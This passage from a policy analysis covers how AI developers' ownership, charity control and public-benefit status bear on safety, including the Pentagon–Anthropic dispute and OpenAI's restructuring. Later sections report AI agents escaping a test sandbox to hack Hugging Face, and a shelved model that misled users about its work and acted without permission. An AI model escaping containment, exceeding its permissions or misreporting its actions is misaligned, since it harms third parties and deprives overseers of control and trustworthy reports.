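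A standard conversion study found that buyouts raised this death rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients after the buyouts. Those patients were less likely to die, so the change in the death rate would understate the harm.

To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients and nursing homes, since most people choose a home close to where they live. Living five miles nearer to a home owned by a private equity firm, relative to the nearest alternative, raised a patient's chance of going there by 2.6 percentage points, but distance was almost unrelated to how ill the patient was. Distance therefore works a little like a lottery that sends otherwise similar people to different owners. With this correction, going to a private equity home raised the death rate by about 2 percentage points, or 11 percent.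 Gupta and colleagues calculate that this amounts to some 22,500 additional deaths over 12 years.

The homes had cut hours per patient by 3 percent for nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care. They had more registered nurses for the sickest patients, and deaths rose proportionally more among the less sick, who depend more on assistants for help with moving and washing. The homes' interest payments more than tripled.

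The Carlyle Group's purchase of the chain HCR ManorCare shows how the financing worked. Carlyle paid about $6.3 billion in 2007, three quarters of it borrowed. In 2011 it sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, which gave its investors a large return, and the chain had to rent them back. ManorCare eventually couldn't pay its rent and interest, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

The 11 percent figure applies most directly to patients who choose a home because it is nearby, though Gupta and colleagues found a similar average for the other patients in a further analysis. The distance method makes the patients comparable, but it can't fully correct for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy. The firms tended to buy larger homes with lower ratings. All the homes in the study were run for profit, so the results don't show how nonprofit homes would compare.

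Earlier studies had been less alarming. Gupta and colleagues report that a study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of worse care for long-term residents, but it didn't measure deaths. Two studies of the COVID-19 pandemic found that private equity homes did as well as other homes or better. The nationwide study provides stronger evidence on deaths among short-stay patients because it is much larger and corrects for the change in who was admitted. The version that Gupta and colleagues published in a finance journal in 2024 kept the estimate of 11 percent.

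### Why similar owners had different effects

The banking studies agree fairly well. Stock thrifts took more risk than mutuals in two separate crises, and banks took more risk after listing. Outside banking, the pollution and injury studies also suggest that stock market pressure can be harmful. The findings on private equity conflict, since its buyouts made factories and shops safer but nursing homes deadlier. Profit-seeking owners did not make nuclear plants less safe.

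Much of this makes sense if owners who care strongly about profit become more careful to prevent harms that cost them money and less careful to prevent harms that don't. The table applies this idea to the five conversion studies.

| Study | Change of ownership | Result | What harm costs the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Esty | Mutual thrifts gain stockholders | More risk | Little when capital is low, because the deposit insurer pays |
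| Falato and Scharfstein | Banks go public | More risk | Limited for the same reason, and the losses come later |
| Hausman | Utilities sell reactors | Better safety | Lost sales as soon as a reactor shuts down |
| Cohn and colleagues | Private equity buys listed companies | Fewer injuries | Lost work, fines and higher insurance premiums |
| Gupta and colleagues | Private equity buys nursing homes | More deaths | Little, because the government pays a fixed daily rate whatever the quality |

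Regulation accounts for part of the difference. Federal inspectors work permanently at every American nuclear plant and can order a reactor to close, so its owner has a lot to lose from visible safety problems. Nursing homes have inspections and public ratings too, but their payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, didn't depend on how well patients did. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare.

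Reputation can have a similar effect if customers can judge what they are buying. Cohn and colleagues, like Shive and Forster, mention research showing that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity buyouts. Diners can avoid a dirty restaurant, but families choosing a nursing home often have to decide quickly and know little about its care, and poor official ratings seem to have had little effect on their choices. Competition may also help. Gupta and colleagues cite a study which found that private equity owners increased nursing staff in competitive markets and reduced it where patients had few alternatives.

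The injury research has some of the best evidence for this explanation, because it compares companies under different rules. ISHN's *Study managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* reports that the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which can require certain safety standards. All of these companies were publicly listed, so legal form can't explain the difference.

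If an AI developer's service keeps failing, customers will notice and can move to a competitor, so a profit-seeking owner has good reason to make it reliable. If the developer's model helps someone start an epidemic, the damage could be many times what the company is worth, and customers can't easily judge that risk beforehand. Ownership is therefore more likely to affect how a developer handles catastrophic risks than how often its service breaks down. That is some reason to worry about stock market listings and short-term investors, but also to make dangerous conduct expensive for every developer. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation does little to change the incentives of a company with $20 billion in sales.

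These averages are also a poor guide to individual organisations. During the housing bust, stock thrifts failed five times as often as mutuals, but more than 88 percent of stock thrifts survived. A supervisor would have learned far more about a thrift's chances by checking its capital and its loans to property developers as well as its legal form.

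## Governments as AI developers

The conversion studies compared one kind of private owner with another. A government that builds AI models is a different case, because it also writes the safety rules and decides how strictly to enforce them.

### Four kinds of state developer

A national laboratory belongs to a government but may have private managers. The US Department of Energy owns Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, but a company set up by the University of Chicago runs it. Argonne has been developing AuroraGPT, a family of language models for scientists, on its own supercomputer.

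Military programmes often use contractors. In the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, contractors trained software to fly a modified F-16. In 2023 the software flew the jet in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

Humain is a state-backed company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025. It offers a family of Arabic language models called ALLaM.

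Apertus, released in September 2025, is a publicly funded open model from two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold and about a sixteenth of the American one. Outsiders can't make this estimate for a classified model, because they don't know its parameter and token counts.

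### Who escapes the AI laws

The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a ministry that put a chatbot on the market would have the same duties as a company. But the Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it also covers a targeting system that a private company builds for the French army. According to the preamble, the Act would apply if the police later used the same system for ordinary crime. A system sold to both an army and a bank is always subject to the Act.

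The exclusion covers AI systems, whereas the systemic-risk duties apply to models. A general-purpose model built only for an army would probably also be exempt, because a developer's duties apply only if it places the model on the market, but the text could be clearer.

In the United States, the New York and Illinois laws seem to exclude government bodies. California's definition of a "person" lacks the phrase that suggests this exclusion, but the state's courts generally don't read a broad word like "person" to include public bodies if that would interfere with those bodies' governmental powers. A state-backed company like Humain is harder to classify. All three laws cover companies, but Humain's lawyers could argue that it is really part of a government. If that argument failed and Humain trained a large enough model, the revenue of the Saudi fund's other companies could make it a large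 frontier developer.

The state laws apply to private firms even when they work for a government. A company that trained a frontier model solely for the Pentagon would still be a frontier developer. However, California makes an exception where SB 53 strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and it lets developers redact published documents to protect national security.

Argonne falls between these cases because a private company operates it. Under the US Constitution, states can't directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work unless Congress clearly allows it. The Supreme Court reaffirmed in 1988 that this protection applies even when a contractor runs the facility. So Illinois probably couldn't enforce its AI law against Argonne, however powerful AuroraGPT became.

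### Why fines work poorly on governments

A government is often immune from penalties unless it has agreed to them. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly consented. Congress then changed the hazardous waste law to allow such fines.

Even where fines are legal, the money may just move between public accounts. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €1.5 million on the EU's own institutions, and the proceeds go into the EU budget, which funds those institutions. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

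The regulator and the offender may also have the same boss. The US Justice Department has long held that one federal agency can't sue another, since both answer to the president. A regulator can shut down a private company, but *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) points out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy.

They add that public managers have more trouble paying for compliance. A private firm can often raise its prices, while a public agency may need politicians to approve new spending. An agency that loses in court can also ask its political allies to change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, obtained an exemption from Congress after losing a series of legal battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam.

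### Violations at public and private facilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested whether public facilities break the rules more often than private ones. For air pollution, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, and governments owned 89 percent of them. The comparisons adjusted for factors such as facility size, earlier violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

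| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
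| A fine after a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences in clean air violations were small. About 11 percent of the plants and hospitals broke the rules in an average year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. Of the enforcement results, only the one for fines is convincing. Konisky and Teodoro give some weight to the water result because their data cover nearly every facility, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

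The 29 percent gap is the most relevant to AI because duties to test and report are also central to the new AI laws. A missed test or a late report is also usually management's fault, whereas contamination may come from a polluted river that the utility can't control.

The study doesn't follow facilities that changed ownership, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Public hospitals, for instance, may treat patients whom private hospitals turn away and have less money for new equipment. The adjustments use figures for the surrounding county, which describe a hospital's patients only roughly. When Konisky and Teodoro added all other large sources of air pollution, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015),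 Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions.

Public managers may also care about more than fines. A manager whose agency can't go bankrupt may still fear a scandal or a lost promotion. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that non-financial and institutional forces may lead facility managers to respond more strongly when regulators step in.

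### Oversight without shareholders

A state developer may still take excessive risks, even though it lacks the usual motive for risk-shifting because it has no shareholders who would profit from a gamble. Europe's state-owned banks were no safer than private ones, and officials can have their own reasons to hurry, such as fear that a rival country will develop advanced AI first.

The better argument for state developers is that more people can inspect them. A legislature can question officials under oath and cut a programme's budget. Government auditors can examine its spending, and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, can demand its records. After the anthrax shipments from Dugway, for example, Pentagon reviewers traced a decade of mistakes and published their findings. A private lab's investors may have less access than these overseers, and the public has almost none.

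Inspectors general have limited independence. The president can dismiss them, and in January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 at once, including the Pentagon's. The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating a sensitive matter on national security grounds, although Congress must be told. This oversight is weakest in secret military programmes, where the AI laws don't apply either.

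### Duties for programmes that can't publish

American state AI laws rely heavily on public disclosure. A military programme can't publish its model's weaknesses, but most of the duties in these laws could be adapted for it.

| Duty on a company | Possible version for a classified programme |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Give it to the legislature's defence and intelligence committees, and publish the parts that reveal no secrets |
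| Report incidents to a state agency | Report them by the same deadline to an inspector outside the programme's chain of command |
| Pay for an independent audit | Admit auditors with security clearances, who repeat the most important safety tests |
| Pay a fine | Stop using the model, or lose funding, until the fault is fixed |

Governments can find outsiders to do this work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Anthropic's models before military use. A regulator could have similar access.

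The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, is a partial precedent. Its experts can enter the sites and see secret information. The board can't fine anyone, but it can issue recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. An AI board could work the same way, though it would need its own computing and testing staff. Its power would depend largely on whether Congress acted when officials ignored it.

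### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also regulate a developer whose products it buys. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the two roles can conflict.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated surveillance with AI when they wrote existing law.

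On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, under two separate laws. The next morning, one of his under secretaries wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about a possible contract.

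Two courts reached different conclusions about these actions. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She set aside the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and held that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

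On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that this law defines supply chain risk more broadly, and that the majority held it requires no bad motive. Anthropic can't alter a model already running on military systems, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

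The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

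The Pentagon's underlying concern is reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical military software creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. A commander needs to know that the software will work during an operation. This need justifies buying from another supplier, and probably also keeping Claude out of the weapons that contractors build.

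The designation is flawed in how it singled out one company. Any developer that trains new versions of its model could change what the model will do, so the majority's reasoning could apply to every such developer. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing a contract term. A rule based on what models can do, or on how much control suppliers keep over them, would have required the Pentagon to examine Anthropic's competitors too.

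This could also make developers less candid about safety. A developer that tells the Pentagon its model is too unreliable for some task now has to consider that the Pentagon might respond with a designation. Officials need such warnings when they review new models before release, and that review is still voluntary.

Legal form doesn't explain the designation, although it may have influenced Anthropic's refusal. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its charitable parent, while Anthropic has to justify one by its mission of building safe AI. This is plausible, but one dispute isn't enough to separate the effect of a company's structure from the effect of its leaders' views.

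Powers to restrict companies by name need stronger safeguards when the government is also the customer. Several departments vote on additions to the Entity List, but in Anthropic's case the head of the department that wanted the contract made the decision. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic, so other officials might have disagreed. Congress could give the decision to a body with no stake in the contract, and require that body to hear from the company first and apply the same test to competing suppliers.

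## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public-benefit corporation

Unlike the Pentagon, which could put pressure on Anthropic as a customer, California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because a charity controlled the company. OpenAI wanted both states' assurance that they would not object to its restructuring, and in return they set conditions on how it makes safety decisions. These conditions are a rare example of AI safety rules that bind a developer because of its legal form.

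### From donations to capped profits

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that ran on donations. Its stated goal was to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no investors, and its directors chose their own successors.

OpenAI's directors soon decided that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and operations into a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion, later committed up to $13 billion, and came to own 49 percent of the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find that these directors apparently had no obligation except to carry out the mission. The subsidiary warned every investor to view the investment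 "in the spirit of a donation".

Investors also agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Under a 100-fold cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The cap was generous, but it reduced the reward for the most extreme outcomes, such as AI taking over much of the economy, so investors had less reason to want the company to gamble on one. Employees also received shares in the subsidiary, which gave them a financial interest in its growth.

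### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's directors used their power over the company in November 2023. The board's six members were chief executive Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company. On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter think the directors were also worried, at least in part, that he was rushing products to market without enough regard for safety. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand.

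Investors had no vote, so Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital lobbied for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. More than 90% of OpenAI employees, including Sutskever, threatened to follow them unless Altman returned and the board resigned. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes the employees' letter, in which they wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

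The board gave in on November 22. Altman returned as chief executive, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. The directors could legally overrule every investor, but they couldn't make the employees stay, and the company would have been worth little without its staff.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit subsidiary would become a public-benefit corporation (PBC) with no cap on profits. The nonprofit would own a large stake but lose control of the company, so it could no longer overrule investors. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit company.

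In *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop OpenAI from diverting charitable assets to private profit. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that it was complying with all its legal obligations. But it had already changed its plan that May, after talks with Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The new plan would still remove the profit cap, but the nonprofit would keep control.

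Under the structure that took effect in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group. Other shareholders can remove directors only if holders of two thirds of their votes agree, and no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation can then choose the replacements, so investors have little formal power.

The Foundation, the charity that oversees the company, is not very separate from it in practice. As of April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

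### The attorneys general's conditions

Bonta set out his conditions in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed and the California Department of Justice (2025) published. Jennings's conditions are very similar, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The table lists the main conditions.

| Subject | Condition |
| --- | --- |
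| Safety decisions | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' returns |
| Board membership | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and most of them must be independent of management. From October 2026, at least two Foundation directors must stay off the company's board |
| Safety and Security Committee | This Foundation committee has an effective right of approval over the company's safety-related actions. It can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. Its chair can't sit on the company's board but can observe all board meetings |
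| Notice to the state | The Foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker appointment rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state |

Directors of a public-benefit corporation normally balance profit against the public benefit, but OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when safety is at stake. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework, but it doesn't specify how directors should weigh safety against profit.

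The company's senior staff must also be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review changes that require notice. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

*OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reports critics' view that the agreement was full of holes, and some are easy to find in the text. The notice requirement gives Bonta time to respond but no veto. The company's board judges whether its own directors are independent. The Foundation can give up the special shares that carry its control, and the conditions that depend on them would then lapse. The agreement also doesn't specify how much risk is too much, or who decides whether a disputed decision is about safety or only business.

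In a press release from the Economic Security Project, a coalition urged Bonta to check, before OpenAI sold shares to the public, whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments.

### Why an ordinary company faces no such conditions

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's mission makes all of humanity its beneficiary. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. The restructuring would change what OpenAI's nonprofit owned and controlled, so either official could have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets and purpose. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for a long time, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to negotiate.

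Suppose instead that Alphabet decided to spend less on AI safety and more on new products. Alphabet's assets belong to its shareholders, so no charity would lose anything. An attorney general could sue if Alphabet broke a law, for instance by misleading its customers, but couldn't demand a safety committee just because the company wanted to reorganise. The same is true of a PBC that no charity controls. A legislature would have to pass a statute to impose similar duties on all of these companies.

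Charity law is a poor basis for regulating frontier AI in general. It gave the states power over OpenAI because its founders had promised to put the public first, but not over an equally dangerous model at Google. The states also had the most leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure. Future founders can avoid this oversight by starting an ordinary company, and OpenAI's experience gives them a reason to do so.

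### Directors who do too much

Critics of companies like OpenAI usually worry that directors with a public mission will do too little to resist investors. Fried and Reiter argue that these directors may also take drastic steps that hurt both investors and the mission, a combination they call "double trouble". This could happen because investors can't dismiss the directors, and a mission such as benefiting humanity is too vague for anyone to reward them for achieving it.

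Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000, the two companies set up a board to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. Most of its directors were independent and chose their own successors. They had much narrower powers than OpenAI's directors, because Unilever kept control of finances and operations.

The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board considered sales there inconsistent with the company's social mission. Several American states sold Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

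Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put the whole company at risk by dismissing Altman, but he returned and most of them left. Sutskever and other staff with a reputation for caring about safety later left too, some to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

They doubt that the current directors will repeat this soon. OpenAI presumably chose them to behave differently, and if they stopped a project, the engineers could take it to a competitor. Fried and Reiter expect the danger to grow in the long run, as new directors face circumstances that nobody can predict. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

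### Profit pressure from employees and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes the more familiar argument that profit will take priority. It builds on Hart and Zingales's theory that small shareholders in listed companies feel little responsibility for harm. If these shareholders would sell to a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting more, directors who want to keep their jobs may adopt that strategy first.

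OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and its nonprofit could refuse any bid. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure came from "superstakeholders", people and companies that the developer depends on and that have a large stake in its future profits. They include employees who own shares, and Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier. OpenAI's founders had weakened shareholders' formal power, but that didn't protect the mission from employees who could leave together.

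Both arguments can explain what happened in November 2023. The directors took an extreme step without securing the support of the people they needed, and those people had financial reasons to oppose it. Employees may also have sincerely thought the board was incompetent, as their letter said, in which case money can't be the whole explanation.

The restructuring is better evidence for drift. OpenAI removed the profit cap, as a major investor wanted, and originally planned to end nonprofit control too. It kept nonprofit control only after two state attorneys general intervened. This suggests that a commitment to put a mission ahead of profit is more likely to last if someone outside the company can enforce it. Fried and Reiter caution that attorneys general may lack the will, resources or political influence to keep enforcing such commitments.

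### How much two cases can prove

The two failures Fried and Reiter describe, at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, come from the only three companies they know of whose investors accepted directors with a mission sharply at odds with profit. The third is Anthropic. Counting from 2000 for Ben & Jerry's, 2019 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic, the three arrangements had lasted about 35 years in total by 2026, with two major crises. That isn't obviously worse than the record of ordinary companies, whose boards also dismiss chief executives and start damaging disputes. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the structure made a crisis more likely.

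It is also hard to know whether the directors made things worse by their own standards. OpenAI might have become just as commercial if they had never challenged Altman, and some of the researchers might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have acted for reasons other than safety, such as personal dislike.

The two cases show that legal control can fail when employees refuse to accept it, and that directors can damage their own cause. But two cases are too few to show whether charity-controlled developers take more or less risk on average. Balla and colleagues could compare the failure rates of savings banks because they had data on 1,160 of them.

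In November 2023, OpenAI's board used a particularly drastic power when it dismissed a popular chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee can instead delay one model and explain why. Employees would have less reason to leave over a delay, so the board's failure in 2023 doesn't mean the committee would fail too.

### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen conclude that unusual structures like OpenAI's have not solved the usual problems of boards, such as conflicts of interest. They propose changing state corporate law to require an AI safety committee at every AI startup.

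The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would track the risks with help from experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the board, and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. They accept that it would cost startups money, but think the danger justifies the expense.

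The proposal would extend one of the better features of OpenAI's structure to developers that have no charitable parent. A committee with its own experts could notice problems that a busy board would miss. But it would mainly advise the board, and the proposal doesn't give it the power to stop a release. In an ordinary company, the shareholders who elect the board could also replace committee members who were too strict.

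The proposal applies to startups, so it would miss Google and Meta, but it might require a three-person company with a harmless product to find three independent safety experts. Using a compute threshold instead would fix both problems. Corporate law also varies by state, and companies can choose where to incorporate, so a requirement in only one state might drive developers elsewhere. A federal requirement would avoid this.

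### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI agents, models that act with little human direction. The agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets.

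By then the new structure had been in place for nine months. The Safety and Security Committee could oversee model development as well as release, so its authority covered the tests. But its power to halt a release would not have helped against models that escaped during testing. To prevent the break-in, someone would have had to insist on better isolation and monitoring beforehand.

The incident shows that a charitable parent and a duty to ignore profit were not enough to make OpenAI's testing safe. It doesn't show whether the committee knew how the tests worked or had asked for changes that the company failed to make. It also doesn't show that an ordinary company would have done better. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. If he is right, legal form is unlikely to be the main cause.

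### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". In the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

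The suit names both the Foundation and the company, but the claims Xinhua describes rest on California's unfair business practices law and public nuisance law, not on the charity's involvement. The state could also use both laws against Google. Florida's Attorney General, whose state had no part in the 2025 agreements, had already sued the Foundation and the company in June over alleged dangers to ChatGPT users, relying on consumer protection law and common law.

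General laws like these apply to every type of developer, but mostly after something has gone wrong. The penalties may also be small. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, though it could count the violations very differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change its practices, which could matter much more than the penalties.

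The 2025 agreement gave Bonta's office regular meetings with OpenAI, but the attack still happened. The meetings may have helped his staff understand the company, though the lawsuit alone can't show whether they did, or whether the state would have acted as quickly against a developer it had never met with.

### The shelved model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that Astra was less safe than its predecessor in two ways. It was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

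OpenAI gave up a more capable product that was almost ready to sell, which is some evidence against the view that profit always takes priority. The mission-only rule for safety decisions is meant to produce choices like this one.

But an ordinary company might have made the same choice. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, and another incident so soon after July would have been very expensive. Bonta had also announced an investigation of OpenAI that month. Jain's explanation concerned test results and doesn't establish whether the Safety and Security Committee or the company's managers made the decision. The commercial sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

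The structure would face a harder test if the managers wanted to release a profitable model that mainly endangered people who would never use it. The committee would then have to stop the release, and the employees, many of whom own shares, would have to accept its decision.

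## Anthropic and xAI as public-benefit corporations

California and Delaware could set conditions for OpenAI because a charity controls it. Anthropic and xAI never had a charitable parent. As public-benefit corporations (PBCs), their commitments to the public rested on state corporate law and whatever their founders put in their charters. xAI gave up its PBC status after 14 months. Anthropic remained a PBC when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

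### What Delaware and Nevada require

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. xAI chose Nevada, which calls these companies benefit corporations and has a somewhat different law.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | One or more specific public benefits, which the charter must name | A positive impact on society and the environment as a whole; the charter can add specific benefits |
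| Directors' duty | Balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit | Consider how decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment |
| Benefit report | At least every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website, using an independent standard |
| Who can sue over the duty | Holders of 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed, of $2 million worth if that is less | Shareholders, directors and anyone else the charter names |
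| Vote needed to drop the status | A majority of the voting shares | Two thirds of each class of shares |

Delaware has made it easier for a company to drop its public-benefit status. The state's 2013 law required a two-thirds vote to do so, and legislators lowered this to a simple majority in 2020. A company can still set a higher threshold in its charter.

Delaware's balancing duty is hard to enforce. A court will accept a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director with $20 billion of Anthropic stock could vote on whether to delay a profitable model and still count as disinterested.

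Listing makes it much easier to bring a case. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so 2 percent of the company was worth about $19 billion, and only its largest shareholders could have met the 2 percent threshold alone. Now anyone with $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offering price, can sue. That shareholder might want more safety or more profit. People harmed by a model still can't sue over the balance between profit and public benefit unless they own enough stock.

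In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had published the reports their states required. Most were small private companies, so the result may not apply to a company with Anthropic's legal resources, but it does show that a legal duty to report achieves little if nobody checks compliance. There is less evidence on whether benefit-corporation status changes how companies behave, partly because most publish so little.

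### xAI drops the status

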